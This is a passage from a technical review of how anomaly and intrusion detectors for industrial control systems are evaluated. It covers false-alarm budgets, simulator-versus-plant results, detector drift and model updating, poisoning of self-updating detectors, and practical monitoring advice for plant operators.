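If leakage raised the scores for familiar attacks in the pipeline experiment, the drops in score on attacks left out of training would look steeper than they were. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) allows a check on this, although its data come from an office network. Zaro left out one family of attacks at a time, such as port scans or password guessing, and set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%. He then repeated the test for three of the four detectors, training them on earlier traffic and testing them on later traffic.

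| Detector | Familiar attacks, random split | Unfamiliar, random split | Familiar, split by time | Unfamiliar, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% | 99.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 100.0% | 40.2% | 99.8% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 25.8% | 96.2% | 18.2% |
| Transformer neural network | 99.9% | 22.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

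Splitting the data by time lowered the scores for familiar attacks only slightly, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks remained, so leakage cannot explain much of it. The random forest did best on unfamiliar attacks in Zaro's test but had the worst result in the pipeline experiment. Good results on one network are therefore weak evidence that the same detector will catch new attacks on another.

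An operator considering a detector trained on labelled attacks can ask the supplier for this kind of table, with whole attack families left out of training, tests run on later data, and the false-alarm rate stated. The supplier's list of attack types also matters, because the result depends on how much those types overlap.

### What the industrial datasets contain

The available data limit how good such tests can be. In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 surveys and comparisons that together cover 83 datasets, including the gas-pipeline data. Only seven of the 18 adequately addressed how to divide data between training and testing, and none reported tests on a continuous stream of data, which is what a detector processes at a plant.

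About half of the 83 datasets have no industrial control layers because they come from office networks or consumer devices. Only 13 come from working sites. Two of those are in the review's industrial control group, one with logs from an energy management system and the other with traffic from a heating and ventilation system. The review lists no attacks for either. The public evidence on how detectors handle attacks on industrial equipment therefore comes almost entirely from laboratories and simulations.

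The labels are also often crude. A dataset may mark one long period as "attack" even though the readings began to drift before it and stayed abnormal afterwards. An alarm raised during the early drift then counts as false, while a detector that responds late may receive no penalty.

A separate study, *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026), examined the attack periods in WADI and two other widely used collections, SWaT (a water-treatment testbed) and HAI (an industrial testbed with simulated parts). It sorted one-minute windows by their most prominent behaviour: a steady drift, a sudden spike, an oscillation, a repeating pattern or rapid switching. HAI has many spikes and drifts, repeating patterns dominate WADI, and SWaT has many readings that hardly change. A detector that does well on HAI may therefore have had little exposure to frozen readings.

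They also trained a random forest on these behaviours. On SWaT, its average F1 was 85.44% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 37.84% when it had to name the behaviour. The researchers warn against treating the drop as proof of hidden failures, because the second task is harder and their own rules produced the labels. The result still matters for mitigation suggestions, because different behaviours may need different responses. A valve that slams shut may require an immediate safety stop, while a slowly drifting sensor may need recalibration. A good score for detecting attacks is little evidence that a tool can tell these cases apart.

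### Training on normal data alone

One could reasonably object that Kus and colleagues tested the wrong kind of detector. Leaving attacks out of training doesn't affect a detector that trains only on normal data, because its training data never contained any.

Detectors trained on normal data avoid part of the problem, but Kus and colleagues note that they generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. Zaro included two such detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. An isolation forest scores a sample by how easily random divisions of the data separate it from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal samples, then flags any sample it rebuilds poorly. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, neither closed the gap on unfamiliar attacks.

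A high detection rate may only mean that the alarm is nearly always on. Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Data4Cyber*, recorded six attack scenarios on a laboratory power network with solar panels and a battery, and found that several of the detectors they tried reached high detection rates this way. The problem is easy to overlook in their dataset because 7,564 of its 12,562 one-second samples belong to attacks. On the whole dataset, a detector that always sounded the alarm would have a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 60% and an F1 of 0.75. At a plant, where attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

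Ozbek and colleagues saw something similar with isolation forests trained only on normal operation. They set the threshold so that 1.4% of normal windows would exceed it, equivalent to about 20 minutes of alarms a day. In the recording with the attacks, the detector that combined all the data sources was in alarm 93% to 95% of the time outside the labelled attacks, equivalent to more than 22 hours a day. Even if lingering effects of the attacks explain some of this, an analyst could not have used the alarm to tell when an attack was happening.

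Harmless changes can have the same effect. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated plant whose devices exchanged messages first by cable and then by radio. On one link, messages arrived every 100 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds over the cable and 0.67 over a disturbed radio channel. Suppose a detector had learned the cable timing and allowed a generous five standard deviations, or 0.1 milliseconds, either way. If the radio delays followed a bell curve, about 88% of the intervals between messages would fall outside that range even without an attack.

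## Eleven detectors on a simulator and on a real plant

A detector that trains only on normal operation needs no examples of attacks, but it is little use if its alarm is almost always on. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, therefore set a tolerable false-alarm rate before measuring how much eleven such detectors could find. The study, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, used a simulated chemical plant and recordings from a real facility that circulates molten sodium. On the real recordings, long-established statistical methods still flagged most of the simulated attacks, while neural networks flagged very little.

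### Two processes and four families

The simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, a public model of a chemical plant that researchers have used as a standard test for nearly three decades (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*). The simulator has 53 channels, each carrying one measurement or command, such as a temperature or a valve position. The sodium loop has 143 channels. Engineers use such loops to test parts for reactors cooled by liquid sodium, but the loops don't need a nuclear core.

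Blakely altered copies of recorded data and left the running equipment alone. Blakely, Li and colleagues had already used this method at Argonne (*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, 2025). They point out that it allows far more freedom than attacking a real sodium facility, and that the unaltered copy shows normal operation at the same moment.

The eleven detectors belong to four families:

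| Family | Detectors | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Hotelling's T², principal component analysis (PCA), isolation forest, change-point detection | Readings far from their usual values or combinations, or changing unusually fast |
| Neural | Autoencoder, LSTM (a recurrent network that forecasts the next readings) | A large error in rebuilding or forecasting the readings |
| Dependency | Bayesian network, correlation-based detector | Channels that no longer vary together as they used to |
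| Causal | DYNOTEARS, NTS-NOTEARS, PCMCI+ | A change in which channels seem to influence which |

Process engineers were using PCA to monitor plants by the early 1990s. It finds the few combinations of channels that account for most of the normal variation, rebuilds each sample from them and measures how far the result is from the original. If a pump's speed and flow normally rise together, a high speed with a low flow produces a large difference, even when each value is ordinary by itself.

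Each detector trained on unaltered data from the same process Blakely tested it on. The three causal detectors and the Bayesian network received only 20 to 30 channels, mostly because learning the links among all the channels would have taken too much computing. These four score zero if the altered channel is not one they receive.

### Keeping the disturbances plausible

Blakely derived nine disturbances from an analysis of how the facility's control actions could become unsafe. Some affect sensor readings and others affect commands. Seven also ran on the simulator, which lacks the equipment for the other two.

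Blakely recorded the range each channel occupies, set a ceiling above it, and scaled every disturbance to the channel it affected. A fixed number of degrees or kilopascals would not work because the same disturbance had to apply to two very different processes. There were four levels of severity. The mildest stays within the normal operating range, the second can go beyond past readings but stays within the channel's bounds, the third lies mostly near those bounds, and the fourth is meant to exceed them.

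The main results are for the second level, where readings stay within their permitted ranges and so don't set off an ordinary limit alarm. The limit alarm Blakely tested for comparison raised no false alarms, but even at the fourth level its median detection rate across eight disturbances was only 10.9%.

"Plausible" here means only that a value falls within its channel's bounds. The plant may still be physically unable to produce that value at that moment. Nearly all the bounds come from past data, except those for two of the simulator's channels, which come from the description of the process.

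### From a false-alarm rate to alarms a day

Blakely set the alarm budget as a false-alarm rate, which is hard to picture until one knows how often the detector decides. The conversion is

false alarms a day = decisions a day × false-alarm rate.

Both processes supplied one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. At one sample every two seconds, the hydropower detector would make 43,200 decisions a day.

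| False-alarm rate | One decision every 30 seconds | One decision every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 a day | 432 a day |
| 0.1% | 3 a day | 43 a day |
| 0.01% | 2 a week | 4 a day |

Blakely chose a false-alarm rate of 0.1% before seeing any results and leaves each site to decide whether three false alarms a day are acceptable. A site that wanted no more than one a week would need a rate of about 0.005%. The study provides little evidence about performance at that rate, because one of its detectors scored about 11,500 normal samples, and 0.005% of those is less than one sample.

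Published false-alarm rates often look worse when converted to alarms per day. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) presents an autoencoder for detecting anomalies in cyber-physical systems and calls its false-alarm rate of 1.14% "relatively low". That rate would produce 33 false alarms a day if the detector made a decision every 30 seconds, and 985 if it made one every second.

However, detectors with the same false-alarm rate can raise different numbers of false alarms. The LSTM produced only about one score for every 20 samples, so at a rate of 0.1% it would raise about one false alarm a week, compared with three a day for a detector that scores every sample. A site that accepted three a day could let the LSTM's rate rise to 2%, and the LSTM might then detect more than the results below suggest.

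### Results at three false alarms a day

The table gives the detection rate of the best classical and the best neural detector for each disturbance, at the second level of severity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A score of 1.00 means the detector flagged every altered sample.

| Disturbance | Plant, classical | Plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors shifted together | 1.00 | 0.12 | – | – |
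| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Sensors fixed at an unusual value | 1.00 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Readings made noisier and less precise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
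| Earlier readings replayed as live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the plant, the classical family reached 1.00 on seven of the nine disturbances, and the neural family never exceeded 0.12. A buyer who had only the simulator's results might reasonably have chosen a neural detector for its scores of 0.90 and 1.00 on two of the simulator's seven disturbances. On the plant, those scores fell to 0.01 and 0.10. The dependency family scored at least 0.84 on five of the simulator's disturbances, but on the plant it detected only the loss of precision, scoring 1.00 on that and 0.02 or less on everything else.

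The classical column overstates what one detector can do, because the best method may differ from row to row. It also shows the best of four methods, while the neural column shows the best of only two, but two extra methods can hardly explain the difference between 1.00 and 0.12.

A low score does not necessarily mean that staff would miss the attack, because these rates count individual readings. An attacked hour has 120 readings, so a detection rate of 12% means about 14 flagged readings per attacked hour on average, compared with about 0.12 false alarms in a normal hour at this budget. If every attacked hour had about 14 flagged readings, staff would surely notice every attacked hour. But the detector could also have flagged every reading in one attacked hour out of eight and none in the others. The published rates do not show which happened.

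The results also show that a good AUC is not enough. On the disturbance that fixes sensors at an unusual value, the autoencoder's AUC was 0.97, yet neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the altered samples within the alarm budget. The two figures may not cover exactly the same levels of severity, but the AUC also includes thresholds that would keep the alarm on for much of the day.

Blakely had expected something different. *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, a set of slides from April 2026, hypothesized that all the main types of detector would be insensitive to changes that are individually plausible but add up, however engineers tuned them. The plan at that time listed eight detectors. PCA, Hotelling's T² and the isolation forest were added later, and without them change-point detection would have been the only classical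 method in the study.

### Why a frozen sensor can look normal

Change-point detection had an AUC of 1.000 on four of the plant's disturbances, but it was no better than guessing on a fifth and worse than guessing on a sixth. Its results vary because its score depends on how fast each channel is changing, how fast that rate is changing, and how much the channel has varied recently.

Suppose a temperature sensor reports 200.1, 200.3 and 200.2 degrees, and an attacker adds five degrees to every reading, making them 205.1, 205.3 and 205.2. The steps between readings are still +0.2 and −0.1, so the change-point score is the same as before. The only unusual step comes when the offset begins. Blakely's disturbance that moves related channels together applies this kind of offset. On the plant, change-point detection had an AUC of 0.500 for this disturbance at every severity level.

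A frozen sensor is even harder for this method. A healthy sensor always has a little noise, but one that an attacker has fixed at a single value does not change at all, so the detector scores it as less suspicious than normal operation. The detector's AUC was between 0.440 and 0.447, while PCA, which compares the readings with their usual levels, had an AUC of 1.000. The stuck level reading in the town's water tank would cause the same problem for a detector that looked only at changes in the level.

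Replay attacks defeated all four families of detector on both processes. The attacker replaces current readings with genuine ones from an earlier period, so the individual values and the relation between channels replayed together can be normal. In a plant that changes little from hour to hour, old readings also look much like current ones. Replay might be slightly easier to detect in a plant whose output follows a daily pattern, because the previous evening's readings would stand out in the morning.

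### Combining detectors without multiplying alarms

Running detectors that measure different things can close some of these gaps. PCA or Hotelling's T² can catch the frozen sensor that change-point detection misses, but adding another process detector would not necessarily help with replay. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), a detector called WD, which checked a physical process against rules based on the plant's design, failed when replayed data hid the plant's true state from the operator. The paper recommends combining such a system with one that monitors the network, where the intrusion may leave other traces.

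Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Poster*, compared both sorts of detector on data from a water-distribution testbed. They scored four detectors with a version of recall designed for events that last some time. GeCo, which learns relations in the physical process, had the best overall score at 0.62, while a detector that checks the timing of network messages scored only 0.20. In attacks that cut off the operator's view of the process, GeCo scored 0.77 and the timing detector 0.12. For denial of service, however, the timing detector scored 0.87 and GeCo 0.55, so an operator who chose by overall score alone would have rejected the better detector for those attacks.

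Running several detectors at once increases the number of false alarms. Four detectors that each decide every 30 seconds at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could raise nearly 12 false alarms a day in total if their errors never coincided. Keeping the total at three would mean lowering each detector's rate to about 0.025%, and each would then detect fewer attacks. Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms, but it misses any attack that only one of them can detect.

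Better ways of combining detectors may reduce this drawback. *One IDS Is Not Enough! Exploring Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection* (Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) reports that combinations of diverse industrial detectors found more than the individual ones, with almost no false alarms. These combinations accounted for the relative timing of alerts. Lenz and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the detectors that suit the attacks other operators are currently reporting, while keeping the rest in the vote. They have not built this system, and they warn that it is unclear which alerts to pass on when several detectors run in parallel.

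### What the test conditions favoured

The sodium loop's steady operation favored classical methods. Blakely divided the loop's record into 2,796 segments and classified 96.4% of them as steady operation and 3.4% as transitions. There were no start-ups or shutdowns. If a plant's readings stay in a narrow band for months, a fixed statistical description of that band is enough to detect even a moderate departure. A plant that often changes its output or product has many normal states, and a fixed description may fit none of them well. Blakely expects neural detectors to outperform classical ones at such a plant, but the data contain too few transitions to test this.

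The neural networks may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Blakely gave every detector one configuration for both processes and never searched for better neural settings. The autoencoder had to compress the plant's 143 channels into four numbers. Results also varied noticeably between training runs on the same data, with a standard deviation of up to 0.125 in the autoencoder's AUC. The study is good evidence against installing an untuned network based on its simulator scores, but it leaves open whether a carefully tuned one would still lose to PCA.

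The test periods fell within the training period, so each detector had trained on the normal version of the same hours it later judged in altered form. This design can test whether a disturbance differs from the plant's own normal behaviour, but not how the detectors would perform in later months. The thresholds also came from training data. A model usually scores normal data it has trained on as more normal than new normal data, so a detector set to three false alarms a day on training data could well raise more on new data. Blakely did not measure the difference, which may be larger for neural networks because they can fit their training data more closely.

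None of the disturbances was adapted to the detector, whereas an intruder with access to it could try out changes and keep those that raised no alarm. The plant also did not react to the disturbances, because they were changes to recorded data. If an attacker opened a valve, the flow would change and the controller would try to compensate, but in an altered recording the downstream readings are unaffected. The missing reaction could make an attack harder to detect than in reality, because the detectors have one less clue. It could also make an attack easier to detect, because a real controller might offset part of the change. Blakely does not establish which effect is stronger.

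The detectors' lower scores on the plant can't be explained only by its being real rather than simulated, because the two systems differ in much more than that. The simulator models a chemical process, and the plant is a sodium loop. The same setting can also affect them differently. For example, four of the detectors, including PCA and the autoencoder, average the 30 highest channel scores at each moment, which is more than half of the simulator's channels but only about a fifth of the plant's.

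### Thirty methods on distillation plants

In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in a larger benchmark of ordinary process faults. They tested 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on the same chemical simulator and on distillation columns at pilot plants, which are small working versions of industrial plants. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all possible detection rates.

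In Hartung and colleagues' supporting information, the methods' average score was 0.906 on the simulator and 0.361 on the real data. The real-data average was 0.491 for the purification of a chemical called OME, 0.376 for a mixture of butanol and water, and 0.216 for water alone. The best method on the simulator, a neural network called LSTM-VAE, scored 0.961 there but 0.360 on the real data, which is about average. WMD-AD, a classical method that ranked 26th of 30 on the simulator, tied for first on the real plants with 0.405.

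Part of the drop probably comes from how the researchers labelled the data. They counted every sample in the simulator's fault runs as faulty, but in the plant data they counted only the samples within a marked period. On this measure, random guessing scores about the same as the share of faulty samples, so every method may have had a higher baseline on the simulator. The change in the methods' ranking is harder to explain this way.

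The four classical methods averaged 0.384 on the real data, slightly above the five groups of deep-learning methods, which averaged between 0.348 and 0.364. This advantage is much smaller than in Blakely's study, and by F1 the classical methods ranked fourth of the six groups. Hartung's results give an operator little reason to pay more for a deep network without a trial, but they don't show that classical methods are generally better.

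Results from outside industry are similar. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared PCA with a widely used neural detector on data from 28 computer servers, with 100 runs per server. PCA performed about as well as the neural detector, and outperformed it when the scoring didn't use point adjustment, a rule that credits a detector with a whole anomaly if it flags any part of it.

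Simulator tests may still help to narrow down a list of candidates. In Blakely's study, detectors that ranked higher on the simulator also tended to rank higher on the plant, although about 22% of pairs changed places at the 0.1% budget. The tendency is weak, and chance could explain it if only the second level of severity counts. The order of the detectors changed more between disturbances than between the simulator and the plant. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the typical agreement between different disturbances was 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator, compared with 0.60 for the same disturbance on both. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an operator reading a supplier's test should look at which attacks it included before asking how closely the test plant resembles their own.

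## Detectors whose picture of normal goes out of date

Blakely's detectors were tested on altered copies of the same hours of data they had trained on, from a plant that rarely changed how it ran. A detector in service runs on data recorded months or years after its training. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) trained a neural detector on normal operation of the SWaT water-treatment testbed in 2015. They set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about nine false alarms a day at one decision every ten seconds. On attack-free recordings from 2017, the rate was about 1%, or three or four false alarms an hour.

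### How a plant drifts away from its detector

Some changes happen slowly, as pumps wear, sensors age and the water gets colder in winter. Others happen within an afternoon, as when an engineer recalibrates a sensor, installs a new valve, updates software or changes a setpoint (a controller's target). In the SWaT data, the same few sensors kept causing the alarms, which suggests that their readings had shifted, but Koistinen and colleagues did not trace the cause.

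A single change can cause both false alarms and misses. Suppose a waterworks raises the target level of a tank from 60% to 75%. A detector trained before the change flags the new normal levels. It also still treats 60% as normal, so it may miss an attack that holds the tank there. If staff raise the alarm threshold to get rid of the false alarms, the detector can miss even more attacks.

Koistinen and colleagues tried resetting the 2015 model's threshold on normal data from 2017 and, separately, retraining the model on that data. Both remedies kept false alarms near the target on recordings from 2019, but neither detected the attacks in those recordings well. The 2019 recordings of plant measurements last only about four hours each and contain five or six attacks, so they can't show precisely how much detection had suffered. Still, operators who tracked only false alarms would have concluded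 that the detector was working again.

### How OWAD tests for a change and adapts to it

*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a method that checks whether normal behaviour has changed before anyone updates the detector. It is meant for neural detectors trained only on normal data. These detectors flag both attacks and harmless changes, so a person has to tell them apart, and OWAD tries to keep that person's workload small.

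OWAD first makes the detector's scores comparable. Raw scores often crowd together, for example between 0.9 and 1.0, so OWAD replaces each with its approximate rank among scores from data already known to be normal. In an example from Han and colleagues, raw scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The order doesn't change, so this step doesn't affect which samples look most suspicious.

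OWAD then sorts the old and new scores into two histograms, by default with five bars each, and measures the difference between them:

D = Σ P × log(P / Q)

Here P is the share of old scores in a bar, Q is the share of new scores in the same bar, and D is zero if the histograms are identical. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, OWAD pools all the scores, divides them at random into two groups and calculates D again. It does this 1,000 times. The result is a p-value:

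p = (1 + shuffles with a D at least as large as the real one) / (1 + all shuffles)

If three of the 1,000 shuffles reach the real value, p is 4/1,001, or 0.4%. OWAD reports a shift when p is below 5%.

The next step selects samples for a person to review. An optimisation procedure looks for a mixture of old and new samples whose histogram resembles the new one. It favours old samples, which people have already checked, and uses as few new ones as it can. In a simplified example with five of each, it keeps three old samples and two new ones. The two discarded old samples represent behaviour that is no longer normal, while the two new ones represent behaviour that may have become normal. OWAD also selects any new sample that scores outside the old range. A person labels the selected new samples and removes any attacks. The unselected ones stay out of the update, so the model should learn to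 treat an attack as normal only if the reviewer mistakes it for normal operation. Han and colleagues left the effect of such mistakes to future work.

Finally, OWAD updates the model. Training on new samples alone can erase much of what a neural network learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. OWAD therefore minimises

training error + λ × Σ Ωᵢ × (new wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

The wᵢ are the network's adjustable numbers. Ωᵢ is large if the network's output on old samples that are still valid depends strongly on wᵢ, so changing wᵢ then carries a high penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

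### Accuracy before and after an update

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on three long records, none of them from industrial equipment: ten years of network traffic from decoy machines at Kyoto University, 214 days of logs from a supercomputer, and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The detector for the supercomputer was updated once, with labels for at most 30% of the samples collected for that update. It was then tested on that date and on later dates, two to three weeks apart.

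| Test date | False alarms, without → with update | Missed anomalies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,404 → 1,491 | 135 → 120 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| 2 | 903 → 701 | 34 → 34 | 0.66 → 0.72 |
| 3 | 6,585 → 2,519 | 39 → 35 | 0.42 → 0.65 |

The update mainly reduced false alarms. Based on the F1 scores, about 27% of alarms at the third date were real without the update and about 48% with it, so slightly more than half of the updated detector's alarms were still false. Ordinary retraining on old and new samples, with the same number of labels, reached an F1 of only 0.43 on that date.

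On the Kyoto traffic, a detector trained on data from 2007 and updated in 2011 had an AUC of 0.88 in 2011 and 0.75 in 2013. The original model scored 0.09 lower in 2011 and 0.22 lower in 2013, which puts it at about 0.53 in 2013, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Logins at Los Alamos changed least.

The scores from the date of the update may be too high, because Han and colleagues randomly split each date's data between updating and testing. Scores from later dates don't have this problem, and the gain was largest at the third date. Han and colleagues also give the supercomputer detector's first F1 score as 0.82 in one table and 0.89 in another, apparently for the same test.

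The amount of labelling needed varied widely. Han and colleagues judged that labelling 5% of samples was enough for the logins, 10% for the Kyoto traffic and 30% for the supercomputer logs. That meant labelling 5,000 connections a year for Kyoto, but fewer than a thousand log entries at the first date for the supercomputer, because many entries were identical.

### Eighteen weeks on a Chinese power grid

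The industrial evidence comes from a trial with a large Chinese electricity company. From October 2021 to February 2022, Han and colleagues collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices in the company's supervisory control system. They report false alarms for three devices they consider representative.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, never updated | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
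|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

If these are totals for the week, the update cut device C's false alarms in week 18 from about 443 a day to 14. The selected samples also helped staff find the causes. Device B's users and file transfers had changed gradually. Device C had restarted after a system update and was running its services in a different order. Reviewing about 200 log entries for device A took an operator half an hour.

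Device A's false alarms rose more than fivefold, but OWAD's test found no shift (p = 0.257 in week 18). This is probably because OWAD compares the whole range of scores, while false alarms come from the few most extreme ones. Operators therefore shouldn't use the test as a substitute for counting false alarms.

The trial also included no known attacks, so it could not measure how many attacks a detector would miss. A detector that never raised an alarm would have had the best result. The data were computer logs, and a method that works on these may not work on measurements of pressure and flow.

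### What updating can cost

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured both sides of the problem on industrial data. They used the output of five detectors on each of three testbeds (SWaT, WADI and HAI), giving fifteen combinations. Each detector predicts or reconstructs readings, or checks them against learned rules. They compared each detector's errors with a reference that records how large the errors usually are during normal operation and how they vary together. They updated only this reference and did not retrain the detectors.

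The study compared three policies. The first always kept the reference from training. The second recalculated it every hour from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier, but paused if more than 20% of the past hour's readings had been unusually high. The third, selective policy used these updates only where errors had stayed well above their normal size for most of the recording.

The table gives the mean AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

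| Policy | Main analysis, all attacks | Supplementary analysis, longest attack in each recording not scored |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.700 |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.779 |
| Update selectively | 0.809 | 0.808 |

The supplementary analysis used hourly updates without the pause, so the columns differ in how the detectors were updated as well as in which attacks they include. In the main analysis, always updating was hardly better on average than never updating, but that average combines large gains and large losses. Three detectors on WADI gained between 0.20 and 0.34. Updating would have reduced accuracy for all eight combinations that the selective policy did not update.

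The SWaT dataset contains a ten-hour attack. Without the pause in updates, about eight of the window's twelve hours would be attack data by the tenth hour of the attack. The next table gives the share of SWaT attack readings detected, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Nothing updated | Only threshold updated | Threshold and reference updated, with pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
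| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

Without updates, four of the five detectors gave false alarms for about 80% of normal operation. Updating greatly improved FuSAGNet. GeCo did not need updating, which cut its detection rate from 68.8% to 5.2% and barely changed its false-alarm rate. NSIBF did better with a new threshold alone. Even the lower false-alarm rates are far too high for most sites. At a rate of 1.3%, a detector that makes a decision every ten seconds would raise 112 false alarms a day.

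Operators could not yet follow the selective policy live, because Shi and colleagues decided which references to update after looking at the whole recording, although they did not use the attack labels. They chose the cut-offs on one detector, and the policy still beat never updating on the other four, with a mean AUC of 0.805 against 0.759. But on recordings from a batch distillation plant, where the test data were process faults, only five of the 17 recommended updates helped and eight did harm.

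### A slow attack as the new normal

If an ageing sensor reads 0.1 degrees higher each day, its reading will always be only 0.4 degrees above the average of the past week, but after a year it will be more than 36 degrees above where it started. A detector that keeps updating its reference will therefore treat the drift as normal, whether age or an attacker caused it. A fixed reference would let the detector catch the drift, but it would also flag every new pump and every cold winter, causing so many false alarms that staff stop reading them.

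Leaving suspicious readings out of the update is only a partial defence. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) showed that an attacker could lead a self-updating detector to accept an attack as normal, even when the detector learned only from data that had raised no alarm. Simpler methods have the same weakness. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which contaminated training data distorted detectors based on PCA, the classical method that did well on Argonne's sodium loop.

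OWAD relies on human review, which takes time. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) replaced the reviewer with labels that the software generates, and achieved F1 scores on network data up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's. This is attractive where nobody has time to label, but it removes the person who might have recognised an attack among the new samples. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a self-updating malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels. Half an hour of review seems worthwhile for a detector that guards a plant.

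*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds two alternatives to retraining after a shift, alerting a person and returning to the previous model. Corrupted data can look like drift, and retraining on them does harm. Returning to the old model may not be enough, because corrupted readings left in a monitor's memory can keep causing false alarms. The paper's procedure therefore filters the data first, tests a new model in two stages before it fully replaces the old one, and blocks retraining for a while after some rollbacks.

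Planned changes are easier to handle. For compressors, Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) suggest suspending the detector's decisions when the machine enters a new operating regime, retraining on the new normal data, and scheduling this around known process changes. The plant has less protection while decisions are suspended, so an operator would want other monitoring in place and a work order confirming that the change was intended.

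### False alarms from drift monitors

If a site retrains whenever a monitor signals drift, false alarms can lead to unnecessary updates, which Shi and colleagues found can do real damage. At OWAD's 5% false-alarm limit, a monthly test on one device that never changes has a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Monthly tests on 20 such devices would produce about one false alarm a month.

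Raj Shekhar Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common monitors for 30 simulated days on census data with no drift. The population stability index (PSI), widely used in industry, depended heavily on how many samples it received each day:

| Samples a day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
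| 300 or more | About 0 |

PSI sorts values into bins and adds up how much each bin's share has changed. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of samples. That is 0.045 for 200 samples and 0.18 for 50, just under the usual alarm limit of 0.2. The census data had 14 variables, so on most days at least one of them was likely to cross the limit.

Another monitor, MMD, raised almost no false alarms but detected almost none of the drift that Singh added in a second experiment. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions at the point where they differ most, did best overall, raising false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 and detecting up to 90% of the days with drift. But its false-alarm count is suspiciously low, since even one test a day at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Singh also writes that a stricter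 limit, adjusted for the number of variables, substantially reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it. The PSI result is more useful to an operator.

A plant that records a value every 30 seconds collects far more than 200 samples a day, but neighbouring readings are so similar that they amount to many fewer independent samples. Plants also have daily and seasonal cycles, so a monitor that compares a January night with a July afternoon will report drift every time.

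### What a site can measure each month

Koistinen and colleagues recommend tracking the false-alarm rate over time, so someone must record which alarms turned out to be false. An accepted average of three false alarms a day comes to about 90 a month. If the alarms were independent, chance would rarely push the total above 110, so 130 would need an explanation. Staff should count each run of false alarms once and note which sensor caused it.

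*Detection of planted test events.* Staff can add simulated attacks to copies of recent recordings, as Blakely did, and run the detector on them. Some events should stay the same each month so that results can be compared. All of them must stay out of the training data. Small sets give only rough estimates. Detecting all 20 events in a set shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate for such events is above about 86%. Before installing an updated model, staff should run the old and new versions on the same events at the same false-alarm rate.

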